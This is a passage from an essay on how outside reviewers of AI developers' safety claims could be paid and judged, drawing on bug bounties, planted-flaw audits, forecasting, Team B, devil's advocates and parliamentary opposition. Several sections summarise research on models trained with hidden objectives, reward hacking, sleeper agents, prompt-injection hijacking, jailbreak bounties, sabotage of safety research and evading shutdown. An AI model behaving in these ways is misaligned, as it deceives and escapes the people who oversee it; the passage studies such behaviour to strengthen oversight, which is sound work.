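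Whoever decides which reports to accept has great power under such a scheme. Curl judges reports about its own code, and in 2026 it began to raise the standard for a low-severity vulnerability, partly to cope with the workload. Its maintainers had sensible reasons, and since October they have assessed all but the worst reports in public, where anyone can object. An AI developer could raise its standard to avoid embarrassment, and it would also keep the deposits on the reports it rejected.

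Leaving the decision to other reviewers has a different drawback, which is that it can penalise a reviewer who sees a flaw when most of the others share a blind spot. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) simulates 20 auditors, five of them malicious, who vote on whether add-ons for AI models are safe and forfeit part of a deposit when outvoted. After 600 rounds, the holdings of fully honest auditors had grown from 100 tokens to 189, and auditors who were right 80 per cent of the time had 148. But the analysis assumes that the honest majority is right.

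The public safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March shows what a developer will pay for when it writes the rules. One category covers hidden instructions that hijack a user's AI agent, and the attack has to work at least half the time. The top reward is $7,500, according to *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI's own staff judge the reports. The 50 per cent rule guards well against invented findings, because anyone with the instructions can repeat the attack and count how often it works.

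The company also runs a private bounty for "universal jailbreaks", single prompts that defeat its safeguards on biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person whose prompt got answers to all five of its test questions from a fresh chat. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward. The company has little room to dispute a full success because the five questions are fixed, but it has discretion over how much to pay for a partial one. Participants sign a nondisclosure agreement, so the public may never learn how many succeeded.

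Both programmes favour flaws that someone can demonstrate quickly. The public bounty may reward findings outside its listed categories if they come with a discrete remedy. A researcher who showed that the company's alignment tests could not detect a deceptive model would have found something much more important than a hijacked browser, but she would have no claim to a reward if she could not offer a remedy.

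### Planted flaws

Someone can also plant a flaw, so that the right answer is known in advance, and see whether the reviewer finds it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to get high scores from the software that graded its answers during training, even where the grading was faulty, and to conceal that aim. Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

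Four teams and one model are too few to measure anyone's skill, and a team that has learned the answer cannot take the test again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used an AI agent instead of human auditors, so they could repeat each investigation 16 times with each set of tools.

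With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best extra tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58 per cent. Tools that looked inside the model did less well. On the models hardest to audit, the average across tools was only 22 per cent, and the agent did worse with nine of the twelve extra tools than with chat alone, partly because the tools distracted it. A technique meant to make models more honest often led them to confess to faults they did not have, and the agent followed the false leads.

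These results complicate the case for deep access. The successful teams in 2025 had the weights and the training data, but a reviewer given that access may not know how to use it. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly weak model, so stronger investigators may learn more with the same tools.

AuditBench would be an incomplete test of human reviewers because it doesn't penalize false accusations or include models with nothing to find. The agent made ten guesses about each of the 56 models and succeeded if any of them was right. A test for reviewers should include sound safety cases, to expose those who object by reflex. Of ten flawed cases, Reviewer A would object to 9 on average and Reviewer B to 9.5, which hardly distinguishes them. Of ten sound ones, A would object to one or two and B to nine.

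The person who planted the flaw knows the answer, so there is little to dispute afterwards. But a developer that helps to prepare the test could tell a favoured reviewer what to look for. AuditBench has eleven authors, ten of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. That is natural for research, but an official test should come from someone other than the developer. The testers could also plant faults in the evidence as well as in the model, for example by giving the reviewer test results for an earlier version and seeing whether she notices.

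People can plant only the flaws they have thought of. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the behaviours they planted came from narrow training and may be easier to find than faults that develop gradually throughout a model. A test with planted flaws can therefore show that a reviewer missed something, but a reviewer who passes might still miss a danger that nobody knows how to create on purpose.

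### Public records, graded by someone else

A review body that publishes its probabilities can build a record for a third party to grade. The grader should include every forecast, since a reviewer who chose her own examples would mostly recall her successes. Similarly, the curl project aims to publish every report it receives, correct or incorrect, after handling it.

The largest test of whether such records help with AI risk comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2022 it asked 169 people for forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known.

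Both groups underestimated progress in AI. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither did better than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

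A reviewer can improve her average score for accuracy by adding easy predictions, such as a 1 per cent chance that the company will go bankrupt this month. To prevent this, the grader should choose the questions and compare each reviewer with others who answered the same ones.

The institute also found practically no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and views about catastrophe by 2100. A reviewer's good record on replications and incidents is therefore a reason to trust her next finding about a test or a safeguard, but little reason to prefer her estimate of the chance of losing control of AI to another reviewer's. Combining forecasts helped more than picking the best forecasters. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, which suggests publishing several reviewers' probabilities side by side.

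A developer that controls the evidence could prevent a forecast from being graded without influencing the grader's opinion, by redacting the facts that would settle it or never running the test. The grader therefore needs a right to see the unredacted material, and should report how many forecasts it could not grade at each company. A body that gives three overall verdicts a year would need ten years to build a record of 30, so each review should contain a dozen or more separate forecasts.

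### Agreeing beforehand what would change minds

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find cruxes, which are events that would provide evidence to settle the matter. They state in advance how each possible result would change their beliefs, which makes it harder to explain the result away.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week exercise in spring 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI, all experts in the field, and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The sceptics typically spent 80 hours on it and the worried group 31. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10 per cent. By the end, the figures were 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent. Many participants did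 not attribute their change of mind to the arguments.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone did not explain their disagreement. They also agreed on more than readers might expect from the headline figures. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at most economically valuable thinking by 2100, and they gave similar chances, 40 and 30 per cent, of some severe harm from AI within a thousand years. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2045, while the sceptics expected this around 2450.

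The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the groups closer to agreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair. Even so, the sceptics cared more about demonstrations of this kind than about theoretical arguments, which is encouraging for evaluators. But developers can affect the answer without lying, because METR is less likely to find a dangerous ability if they give it less access. The sceptics will then treat the lack of a finding as evidence for their view.

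The method could be more useful to a reviewer and a developer because they usually disagree about something narrower. Suppose they dispute whether the developer's monitoring would catch a model sabotaging safety research. They could agree to have an outside team stage 50 acts of sabotage. If the monitoring catches fewer than 35, the developer will raise its published estimate of the risk. If it catches more than 45, the reviewer will withdraw her criticism. If the result falls in between, neither has to change position, but readers will still learn how many acts the monitoring caught.

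Although the outside team judges this test, the developer can still influence it by agreeing only to tests it expects to pass or by delaying the others. Under the agreement, a test could count as failed if the developer has not allowed it within 90 days. Important disagreements may also be left out because no quick test would settle them. The two sides should publish a list of these so that nobody mistakes the tested questions for the whole dispute.

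### A pay scheme that combines them

Suppose a fund, financed by a levy on all frontier developers, employs the reviewers and assigns them to companies. To join the fund's pool, a team reads 20 safety cases, ten of them with planted flaws. The team must object to at least seven of the flawed cases and at most three of the sound ones. Reviewer A would pass about 94 per cent of the time, and Reviewer B would almost never pass.

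A team that passes receives a fixed fee of $400,000 for each review. Before the review starts, the team and the developer each propose claims they disagree about that can be checked within six months, and the fund selects 20 of them. After the team has studied the evidence, it and the developer each give a probability for every claim. The fund then draws five claims at random and pays an independent second team to check them. For each claim checked, the first team gains or loses $40,000 × (0.25 − Brier penalty).

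The table shows what a team can expect if it believes each of the five claims has a 30 per cent chance of being true.

| What the team says | Expected penalty | Expected pay per checked claim | Expected pay for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.21 | +$1,600 | +$8,000 |
| 50% | 0.25 | $0 | $0 |
| 0% | 0.30 | −$2,000 | −$10,000 |
| 90% | 0.57 | −$12,800 | −$64,000 |

Because of the 0.25 in the formula, a team that says 50 per cent every time earns nothing extra. A team that was certain and right about all five would earn $50,000, and a team that was certain and wrong about all five would lose $150,000 of its fee.

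The team can also report flaws that are not on the list, with a deposit that depends on their importance. If missing a flaw is *k* times as bad as raising a false alarm, the deposit should be the bounty divided by *k*. Leaving aside the cost of filing, the team then gains from reporting whenever its chance of being right is above 1/(*k* + 1), which is also the point at which a reviewer should object. For a flaw serious enough to change a decision about release, the fund might set *k* at 9, with a bounty of $90,000 and a deposit of $10,000, so the team gains from reporting if its chance of being right is above 10 per cent. For a minor flaw, with *k* at 1, the bounty and the deposit might both be $5,000, and the team should be more than half sure. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) uses a similar structure for AI auditors, rewarding them for each bad answer they catch and penalising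 them for false alarms.

A panel with no ties to the developer would see the full evidence and decide whether a flaw is real and how serious it is. Teams will be tempted to exaggerate, as people who report bugs to curl do. A team sure it had found only a minor flaw would gain by filing it as serious if it thought the panel was more than 15 per cent likely to agree. The panel should therefore publish its decisions and follow its precedents.

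Every year a separate grader would publish a table of each team's forecasts and results, and the fund would give more reviews to the more accurate teams. The table would also include developers' forecasts. A developer that had repeatedly given a 2 per cent chance to flaws that turned out to be real would find its next risk report harder to defend.

These sums are illustrative, and the fund would have to adjust them as it learned how teams responded. A team trying to maximize its pay would spend its time on the 20 claims and on flaws it could prove to a panel. The fund should therefore reserve part of the fixed fee to pay for an open-ended search for dangers that nobody can yet test, perhaps a quarter of the team's hours, and should not score what the team writes about them.

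## Critics by assignment: devil's advocates, red teams and Team B

Someone has to carry out an open-ended search for dangers, and many organisations give a person or team the role of critic. The critic argues against a plan because it is her job, whatever she believes. This assigned dissent guarantees that somebody objects, but objections don't necessarily improve decisions.

### The Catholic Church's devil's advocate

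From 1587 the Catholic Church employed a lawyer, the Promoter of the Faith, to argue against making people saints. People nicknamed him the devil's advocate. When a candidate's supporters submitted their evidence, he had to write objections to it, even if he admired the candidate. He might argue that a witness was unreliable or that an alleged miracle had a natural cause. The supporters' lawyer replied in writing, and officials read both sides before advising the pope.

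Pope John Paul II reformed the procedure in 1983. An official called a relator now supervises a historical study of the candidate's life, which is supposed to include unfavourable evidence. There is still a Promoter of the Faith, but he mainly chairs the theologians who assess the study. John Paul II canonised 482 people, more than his predecessors had in the previous four centuries. Writers often cite this number to show what happens when an institution silences its critic.

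The rise in canonisations is poor evidence for that. The same reform halved the usual number of miracles required. It also let a case open five years after the candidate's death, whereas the Church had normally waited 50 years before debating a candidate's virtues. The pope himself wanted more saints, especially from outside Europe. Of the 482 saints, 340 belonged to three groups of martyrs, from Korea, Vietnam and China. Earlier popes had beatified nearly all of them, the step before sainthood, so the old procedure had dealt with most of their cases. Above all, nobody can check whether the newer saints deserve the title less. Canonisations would have risen whether the devil's advocate had been stopping bad cases, stopping good ones or just slowing everything down.

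The Catholic Church still hears from critics. When it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, officials interviewed the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had written a hostile book about her. Hitchens believed his own criticisms, whereas an assigned critic may not.

### Experiments with assigned critics

Psychologists and management researchers have tested assigned critics in laboratory experiments that give different groups the same problem. In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared three ways for a group to choose a business strategy. In devil's advocacy, half the group proposed a plan and the other half attacked it. In dialectical inquiry, the critics also had to build a rival plan from opposite assumptions. In the consensus method, the group talked until it agreed.

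Judges rated the recommendations and assumptions of the dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy groups above those of the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to work together again. A company that uses an assigned critic may therefore make better plans but find that its staff resent the process.

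Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, explained part of the advantage with new data. Groups that used either form of structured conflict did significantly better than their average member would have done alone, while consensus groups did not. The consensus groups apparently failed to use much of what their members knew.

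Researchers disagree about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 groups and, contrary to the 1986 result, found that those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, though they took longer to finish their plans. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the laboratory studies found that devil's advocacy beat the "expert" approach, in which people receive an adviser's plan and no criticism of it. The case for dialectical inquiry was less clear.

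These studies mostly compare an assigned critic with no critic. A developer that can recruit people who really doubt its safety case needs to know how an assigned critic compares with a sincere one. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested this in two experiments published in 2001. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes the first. Each participant discussed a compensation case with people whose arguments the experimenters had in fact written in advance. Two of these people shared the participant's preference for a low award, and in some groups a third argued for a high one. Some participants believed that the third person was sincere, and others that the experimenter had asked that person to play devil's advocate, but the arguments were identical. When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, those who had heard a devil's advocate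 mostly thought of further support for their original view.

The second experiment tested an obvious explanation, that participants were unsure what the devil's advocate really believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, told some groups that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, told others that she disagreed with it, and left the rest in doubt. They then compared the number and quality of the groups' solutions. Groups with a sincere minority did better than groups with any of the three kinds of devil's advocate, including the one who believed what she was saying. This suggests that hiring a true sceptic as official critic may not solve the problem, since colleagues may take her less seriously simply because she holds that role.

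Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, found a similar pattern outside the university. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three and tracked what information each group requested. Groups tend to seek information that supports the option they already favour. Real disagreement among members reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did, partly through its effect on members' confidence.

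More thought or a fairer search does not always lead to the right answer. But a sincere dissenter can help a group find it even when she is wrong. In later experiments, where each member of a group held different clues, groups whose members disagreed at the start found the best option more often, even if none of them had initially preferred it.

### Why listeners discount an assigned objection

In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. A sincere dissenter may be persuaded, and until she is, the majority has to keep looking for better reasons. A devil's advocate will stop when the exercise ends, so the majority can just wait for that. Its members may also become more confident, because they feel they have considered the other side.

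Listeners are partly right to discount an assigned critic, since she would have objected to a good plan too. But her reasons may still be sound. If she points out that a safety case assumes models behave the same way in tests as in real use, the safety case depends on that assumption no matter who points it out. Nemeth's participants saw the same arguments from both kinds of critic, so those who gave them less thought because of a label missed something useful.

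Red teams largely avoid this problem because anyone can rerun a successful attack, whether or not the red-teamer believed the safeguards were weak. Assigning critics works less well for judgements, such as whether the evidence in a risk report is strong enough, because readers cannot quickly test the critic's argument and have to decide how much effort to spend on it.

### Team B

The members of Team B, unlike a devil's advocate, believed the case they argued. In 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, suspected that American intelligence was underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. It asked for a "competitive analysis" by outsiders with access to the same secret data. William Colby, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency, resisted. His successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976, when President Ford faced a challenge from the right of his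 party (Los Angeles Times, 1993).

One of the three panels studied Soviet air defences and another studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The third, which most people mean by Team B, studied Soviet objectives under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. Pipes and his colleagues wrote in *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), now in the CIA's archive, that the organisers had deliberately chosen members known for a "more somber view" of the threat. The panel members had at most twelve weeks, which they admitted was too little.

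They wrote ten papers on subjects from civil defence to anti-satellite weapons, and concluded in every one that the official estimates had understated the Soviet effort. That uniformity is a reason for caution, because a panel chosen for its opinions would probably have found a consistent bias whether or not the agency had one.

Soviet documents became available after the Cold War, so Team B is a rare case in which outsiders can grade a critic's claims.

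| Team B's claim in 1976 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war, and were building forces to do so | Soviet archives indicate that they mainly wanted forces that could survive an attack and strike back |
| Soviet programmes were self-generated, and not mainly a reaction to American ones | Largely right, though the main cause was the inertia of the arms industry and not a plan for victory |
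| The Soviet Union would have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | It had about 235, according to the historian Anne Hessing Cahn |
| Work on a mobile long-range missile, the SS-X-16, would continue apace | The Soviet side found the missile unsatisfactory and agreed to give it up in arms talks |
| The Soviet navy might already have deployed new, non-acoustic means of finding submarines | No system that threatened American missile submarines has come to light |

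The archival evidence on missiles and Soviet aims comes from Podvig (2008), *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*. The panel's reasoning was weakest on submarines. Its members knew that the Soviet Union had spent heavily on detecting submarines, found it hard to understand why no system had appeared, and suggested that one might already be in service. By that reasoning, finding a system and failing to find one would both have supported their view.

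Before 1976, American intelligence estimated that the new Soviet missiles had an error of about 470 metres, meaning that half the warheads would land within that distance of the target. After the accuracy panel challenged this figure, official estimates generally assumed about 400 metres. According to Soviet records, the true figure was 650 to 700 metres, so the new estimate was further off than the old one. Podvig considers the change small in itself, but later estimates exaggerated the accuracy of the next generation of missiles too. By 1991, the Soviet Union had barely reached the ability to destroy American missile silos that US intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier.

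Team B's defenders make their best case on method. The panel sensibly warned against "mirror-imaging", accusing the official analysts of assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025) credits the panel with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat, and argues that the same mistake persists. The encyclopedia entry *Team B* cites a defender who believes that Russian sources support the panel on all the key issues. That is hard to reconcile with Podvig's documents, in which he found neither a plan to fight and win a nuclear war nor the capability to do so. According to Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, Cahn found that some of the CIA estimates the panel had criticised were themselves exaggerated, particularly those of military spending.

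Senators disagreed at the time about whether the exercise was fair. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1978), in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, supported outside review but concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the result on Soviet objectives. It also criticised the intelligence agencies for sending fairly junior analysts to debate famous opponents. Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort".

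Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that a panel meant to challenge an official view should consist of people who doubt it. He suggested that a similar panel in 1962 might have consisted of analysts who had doubted the "missile gap", the earlier belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. But his example also shows the weakness of his argument, because those doubters would have corrected an estimate that was too alarming, whereas the board in 1976 had decided in advance that the estimates were not alarming enough. A fourth panel, of people who thought the estimates too high, might have noticed that the accuracy figure was already too high.

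Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had reviewed the process without judging who was right, even though the quality of an estimate depends above all on its accuracy. This is a strong objection. The committee thought the technical panels had been the most constructive because they and the agencies had listened to each other, but on missile accuracy this exchange was followed by a worse estimate. Team B's members believed what they argued, which made them harder to ignore than a devil's advocate would have been but did not make their claims more accurate. Nobody involved was penalized for being wrong.

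### Israel's permanent contrarians

Team B disbanded after finishing its report, whereas Israel set up a permanent critic after Egypt and Syria surprised it in the war of October 1973. Military intelligence created a control department in 1974 on the recommendation of a committee of inquiry, according to Al Majalla's *How Israel misread Hamas*. The department is known as Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for "on the contrary", and its task is to argue against the accepted assessment.

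There is little public evidence about the unit's influence. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of military intelligence's research division, wrote in 2007 that experienced officers staffed it and that its papers went to all the main decision-makers. According to All Israel News' *IDF implements radical changes in its intelligence branch after Oct 7 failures*, it had shrunk to two officers by October 2023, and their authority covered the research division's assessments but not the rest of military intelligence.

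In the weeks before the attack of 7 October, the prevailing assessment was that Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet in Gaza. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* describes how the head of the unit challenged that assessment four times. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were drawing closer and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. He made this argument in written notes to senior military and political leaders on 21 and 26 September, and at intelligence meetings on 26 and 27 September.

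The account comes from a letter he wrote two months after the attack, and he had an obvious interest in the story. But the notes were dated and had many recipients, so others could have contradicted him. He apparently did not foresee the form or scale of the attack, but he was right about the main point. His warnings changed nothing important, even though he did his job as the assigned critic.

His title may have been part of the reason. The office had to oppose whatever most analysts believed, so its readers would have expected such a note whenever the official view was reassuring. The public does not know how many earlier notes had predicted wars that never came. Without that record, neither the recipients nor later critics can say how much attention the September notes deserved.

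Another problem was that other people had the most specific evidence. IDA, an American defence research institute, found that many junior analysts and border sentries had raised the alarm. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* describes mid-level officers who ignored them, and staff who passed on single reports without context. A former head of the contrarian office argues there that a strategic warning must draw on all sources. The September argument reportedly rested on regional politics, and it would have been much harder to dismiss if it had been combined with what the sentries had seen.

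These sentries and analysts were sincere dissenters, and their superiors ignored them too. The advantage sincere dissent showed in the laboratory depends on people listening. The dissenter in Nemeth's experiments was an equal, but in an army she may be a conscript. Israel has since enlarged the contrarian office, extended its authority to all of military intelligence and raised its head to the rank of brigadier general. These changes address rank and access, but don't require anyone to answer the office's papers. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, argues that groupthink and contempt for the enemy returned even though Israel had spent decades studying 1973. A fuller account may take years, since Israel was still waiting for a state commission of inquiry in October 2026 (Helm, 2026, *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*).

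### Two advocates or one investigator

Courts in Britain and America rely on assigned critics at every trial. Each side's lawyer argues for her client whatever she privately thinks, and a judge or jury decides between them. In the inquisitorial systems common in continental Europe, a judge or other official directs the search for evidence.

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker compared the two approaches in experiments. In one, they first gave participants a reason to expect that a defendant was guilty. This expectation affected verdicts less when two opposing advocates presented the evidence than when one neutral person did. In another, law students could buy facts about a case. When the early facts went against their client, students acting as opposing lawyers kept searching longer than neutral investigators did.

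Because the lawyer with the weaker case searched harder, the evidence the court saw looked more evenly balanced than it was. Suppose a developer runs 100 tests of its monitoring and 95 go well. If an advocate for the company presents its five best results and a critic presents the five failures, readers see five successes and five failures. Both sides should therefore have to say how many tests they looked at and how they chose the ones they present.

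Taking a side also changes what honest experts believe. In 2013 Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid about 100 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files, telling some that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous. An evaluator appointed to make the case against a model may likewise come to sincerely believe that it is more dangerous.

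In an experiment that Block, Parker and colleagues reported in 2000, participants acted out disputes in which one side might be hiding a decisive fact. A questioning judge was better at uncovering the fact when only that side knew about it, while opposing parties were better when the other side had some clue. Frontier AI usually resembles the first situation, since only the developer knows how it trained its model. A critic therefore also needs an investigator's powers to demand documents and question staff, though she can argue as forcefully as a lawyer once she has found a lead.

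### Sceptics inside the company

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team is a standing group of in-house critics who look for ways the company's safety methods could fail. In early 2024, one of the team's first projects built "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behaviour that survived safety training. Like a red team's attack, such a demonstration persuades people regardless of who assigned the work.

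In 2025 the team and METR each reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk. Both accepted that the risk was very low or low, but doubted parts of the argument. The two reviews and Anthropic's own drafting led the company to revise its account of how sabotage might happen and change some of its training practices. Its report writers did not accept every objection.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic dealt with many of them, the published version listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones. One remaining doubt was whether Claude Opus 4 could pursue a bad aim "instinctively", without writing anything incriminating in its reasoning. METR thought this unlikely and said the possibility only slightly reduced its confidence in the conclusion, a qualification that a critic assigned to oppose the report would have had no reason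 to add.

The internal team can object while a plan is still easy to change, and its members know which colleagues to ask. But the company they criticise pays their salaries. Outsiders can criticise more freely but know less, so a company benefits from having both. The agreement between the internal team and METR is weaker evidence than two separate verdicts would be, because METR had read a draft of the internal review before finishing its own. In future, each team could deposit a dated first draft with a third party before seeing the other's work. Readers would then know which objections the teams had found separately, and whether either had softened its view afterwards.

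### Appointing, rotating or assigning the critic

A review body can assign people to search for particular flaws, such as a way past the monitoring or an error in a test. It hardly matters whether they believe the flaw exists, because others can check what they find. They must also be free to report that they found nothing. The Church's promoter had to object to every candidate for sainthood, so his objections alone could not distinguish a weak candidate from a strong one.

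Judgements that nobody can check quickly are better reviewed by people who already disagree with the developer. Team B shows the danger of choosing them all from one side. A panel should include both people who think the developer overstates the danger and people who think it understates it, and someone other than the developer should choose them. They should be senior enough to argue with the developer's chief scientist on equal terms. Each should write down a probability before the discussion starts, so that someone can later check it against the evidence, as the Soviet archives made possible for Team B's estimates.

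Rotating the critic's role might prevent one person from becoming the resident pessimist whom everyone ignores. Colleagues who have taken a turn may also be more patient with the next critic. None of these experiments tested rotation, and it has a clear drawback in AI, where a newcomer may need months to understand a developer's systems. One compromise is to keep a small permanent staff for continuity and bring in other specialists for a year or two at a time.

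The company should have to answer any critics in writing within a fixed time, and say what evidence would change its position. Israel's contrarian office could send a note to every important figure in the country's defence, but recipients who disagreed did not have to explain why.

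## Parliamentary opposition as a model

The British government's official critic, the Leader of the Opposition, can make the government answer questions, which Israel's contrarian office could not do. The Leader of the Opposition heads the largest party outside the government and questions the prime minister on most Wednesdays when the House of Commons is sitting. On 18 November 2026, the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, used all six of her questions to ask about welfare reform, the day after a review of young people and work was published. Self (2026), in *PMQs verdict*, thought the most revealing exchange came after she had finished, so the right to ask questions does not ensure revealing answers.

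Like the sincere dissenters in Nemeth's experiments, opposition politicians mostly believe what they say. They also want to replace the government, and much of the case for parliamentary opposition depends on that ambition. A party that may soon have to govern has reason not to make promises it can't keep, or accusations that its own ministers will later find to be false.

### His Majesty's Opposition

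The phrase "His Majesty's Opposition" began as a joke in an April 1826 Commons debate about a minister's salary. John Cam Hobhouse remarked that objections were hard on His Majesty's ministers but harder still on "his majesty's opposition", who had to make them. Members laughed, but George Tierney, a veteran of the opposition benches, took up the phrase and said that his side was in effect a branch of the king's government. In the previous century, politicians had often regarded organised opposition to the king's ministers as close to disloyalty. Lord Stanley later credited Tierney with the maxim that an opposition's duty was "to oppose everything, and propose nothing", which would make criticism automatic, whatever the merits of the proposal.

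*The Principle of Loyal Opposition* (Waldron, 2011) connects the principle with reasonable disagreement, in which people can differ about what is good for their country without either side betraying it. On Waldron's account, loyalty is mainly something the government must assume of its opponents, even when they want radical change, rather than a test they have to pass. He finds the principle most clearly in systems that give the opposition and its leader an official role. He also sees versions of it in American-style constitutions, although RealClearPolicy's *Majority Rule and The Loyal Opposition* (2025) notes that the term "loyal opposition" has no legal meaning in the United States.

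### What Westminster gives the opposition

Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, defines the Official Opposition as the largest minority party that is prepared to take office if the government resigns. Its leader and senior colleagues form a shadow cabinet. Each member has a field in which to criticise the government and outline alternative policies (*Parliament*, 2026).

The public has paid the Leader of the Opposition a salary since 1937. City AM's *Tax return* puts Keir Starmer's earnings as Labour leader and an MP at £146,583 in 2023–24, about £60,000 more than an ordinary MP earned then. An MP's basic salary has since risen to £98,599, according to IPSA's *Guidance on pay, leave and pensions for MPs* (2026). A legal formula tied to senior civil servants' pay sets the leader's entitlement. The Cabinet Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Ministerial and Other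 Salaries Act 1975 (Amendment) Order* (2026) states that officials had misapplied the formula since 1997. It also shows how the formula protects the opposition leader, who decides for herself whether to take the full amount even though the prime minister has frozen ministers' pay.

Opposition parties also receive "Short money", named after the minister who introduced it in 1975. The Members Estimate Committee's *Consolidated list of provisions of the Resolutions of the House* (2026) gives the rates for 2025–26 as £22,853.25 for each seat won at the last general election and £45.64 for every 200 votes. The Official Opposition gets a further £1,064,739.30 to run its leader's office. The Conservatives won 121 seats and about 6.8 million votes in 2024, so their total for the year is roughly £5.4 million. They may spend it on research, shadowing ministers and developing alternative policies, but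 not on campaigning or fundraising. An independent auditor must certify the spending, and a party that doesn't publish audited accounts gets no more until it does.

The amount of funding depends on votes already cast, so the government cannot adjust it according to how harshly the opposition criticises ministers. A majority of MPs can still change the formula. In 2015 the government proposed a cut, and the Institute for Government pointed out that this might make it harder for parties to hold ministers to account and develop policy. The government backed down after other parties protested.

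Parliament's rules and customs supply the rest. The Hansard Society's *Back to Business* (2024) lists the main ones:

- The leader may ask the prime minister up to six questions a week, against two for the leader of the next-largest opposition party.
- The Official Opposition chooses the subject of debate on 17 of the 20 days that each session reserves for opposition parties.
- If the leader proposes a motion of no confidence in the government, ministers by convention quickly make time for a debate on it.
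- An opposition MP chairs the Public Accounts Committee, which examines how the government has spent public money.

### Does the prospect of power make critics careful?

Voters do sometimes punish a party for what it said in opposition. Before the 2010 election, Liberal Democrat candidates signed a pledge to vote against any rise in university tuition fees. The party then joined a coalition government that nearly tripled the maximum fee, and in the 2015 election it fell from 57 seats to 8. Its voters had other reasons to leave, including the coalition itself, but the broken pledge hurt the party's reputation for years.

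Politicians seem to be punished less for making false charges than for breaking promises. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on the claim that the United States had fallen behind the Soviet Union in missiles. Within weeks of his inauguration, his defence secretary told reporters that there was no missile gap, and Kennedy suffered little for it. Any penalty may also fall on someone other than the critic who earned it, such as a later party leader. Labour spent 14 years in opposition after 2010, and two of the three leaders it elected in that time never became prime minister.

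Opposition parties support governments more often than their weekly clashes suggest. Richard Rose found that British oppositions in the 1970s let roughly three-quarters of government bills through without voting against them in principle. *Opposition Distinctiveness in Parliaments* (Louwerse and van Well, 2026) describes a study of 11 countries. In most of them, a majority of opposition parties behaved "quite" or "very" consensually. Only two parties in the study, both Italian, were consistently very confrontational.

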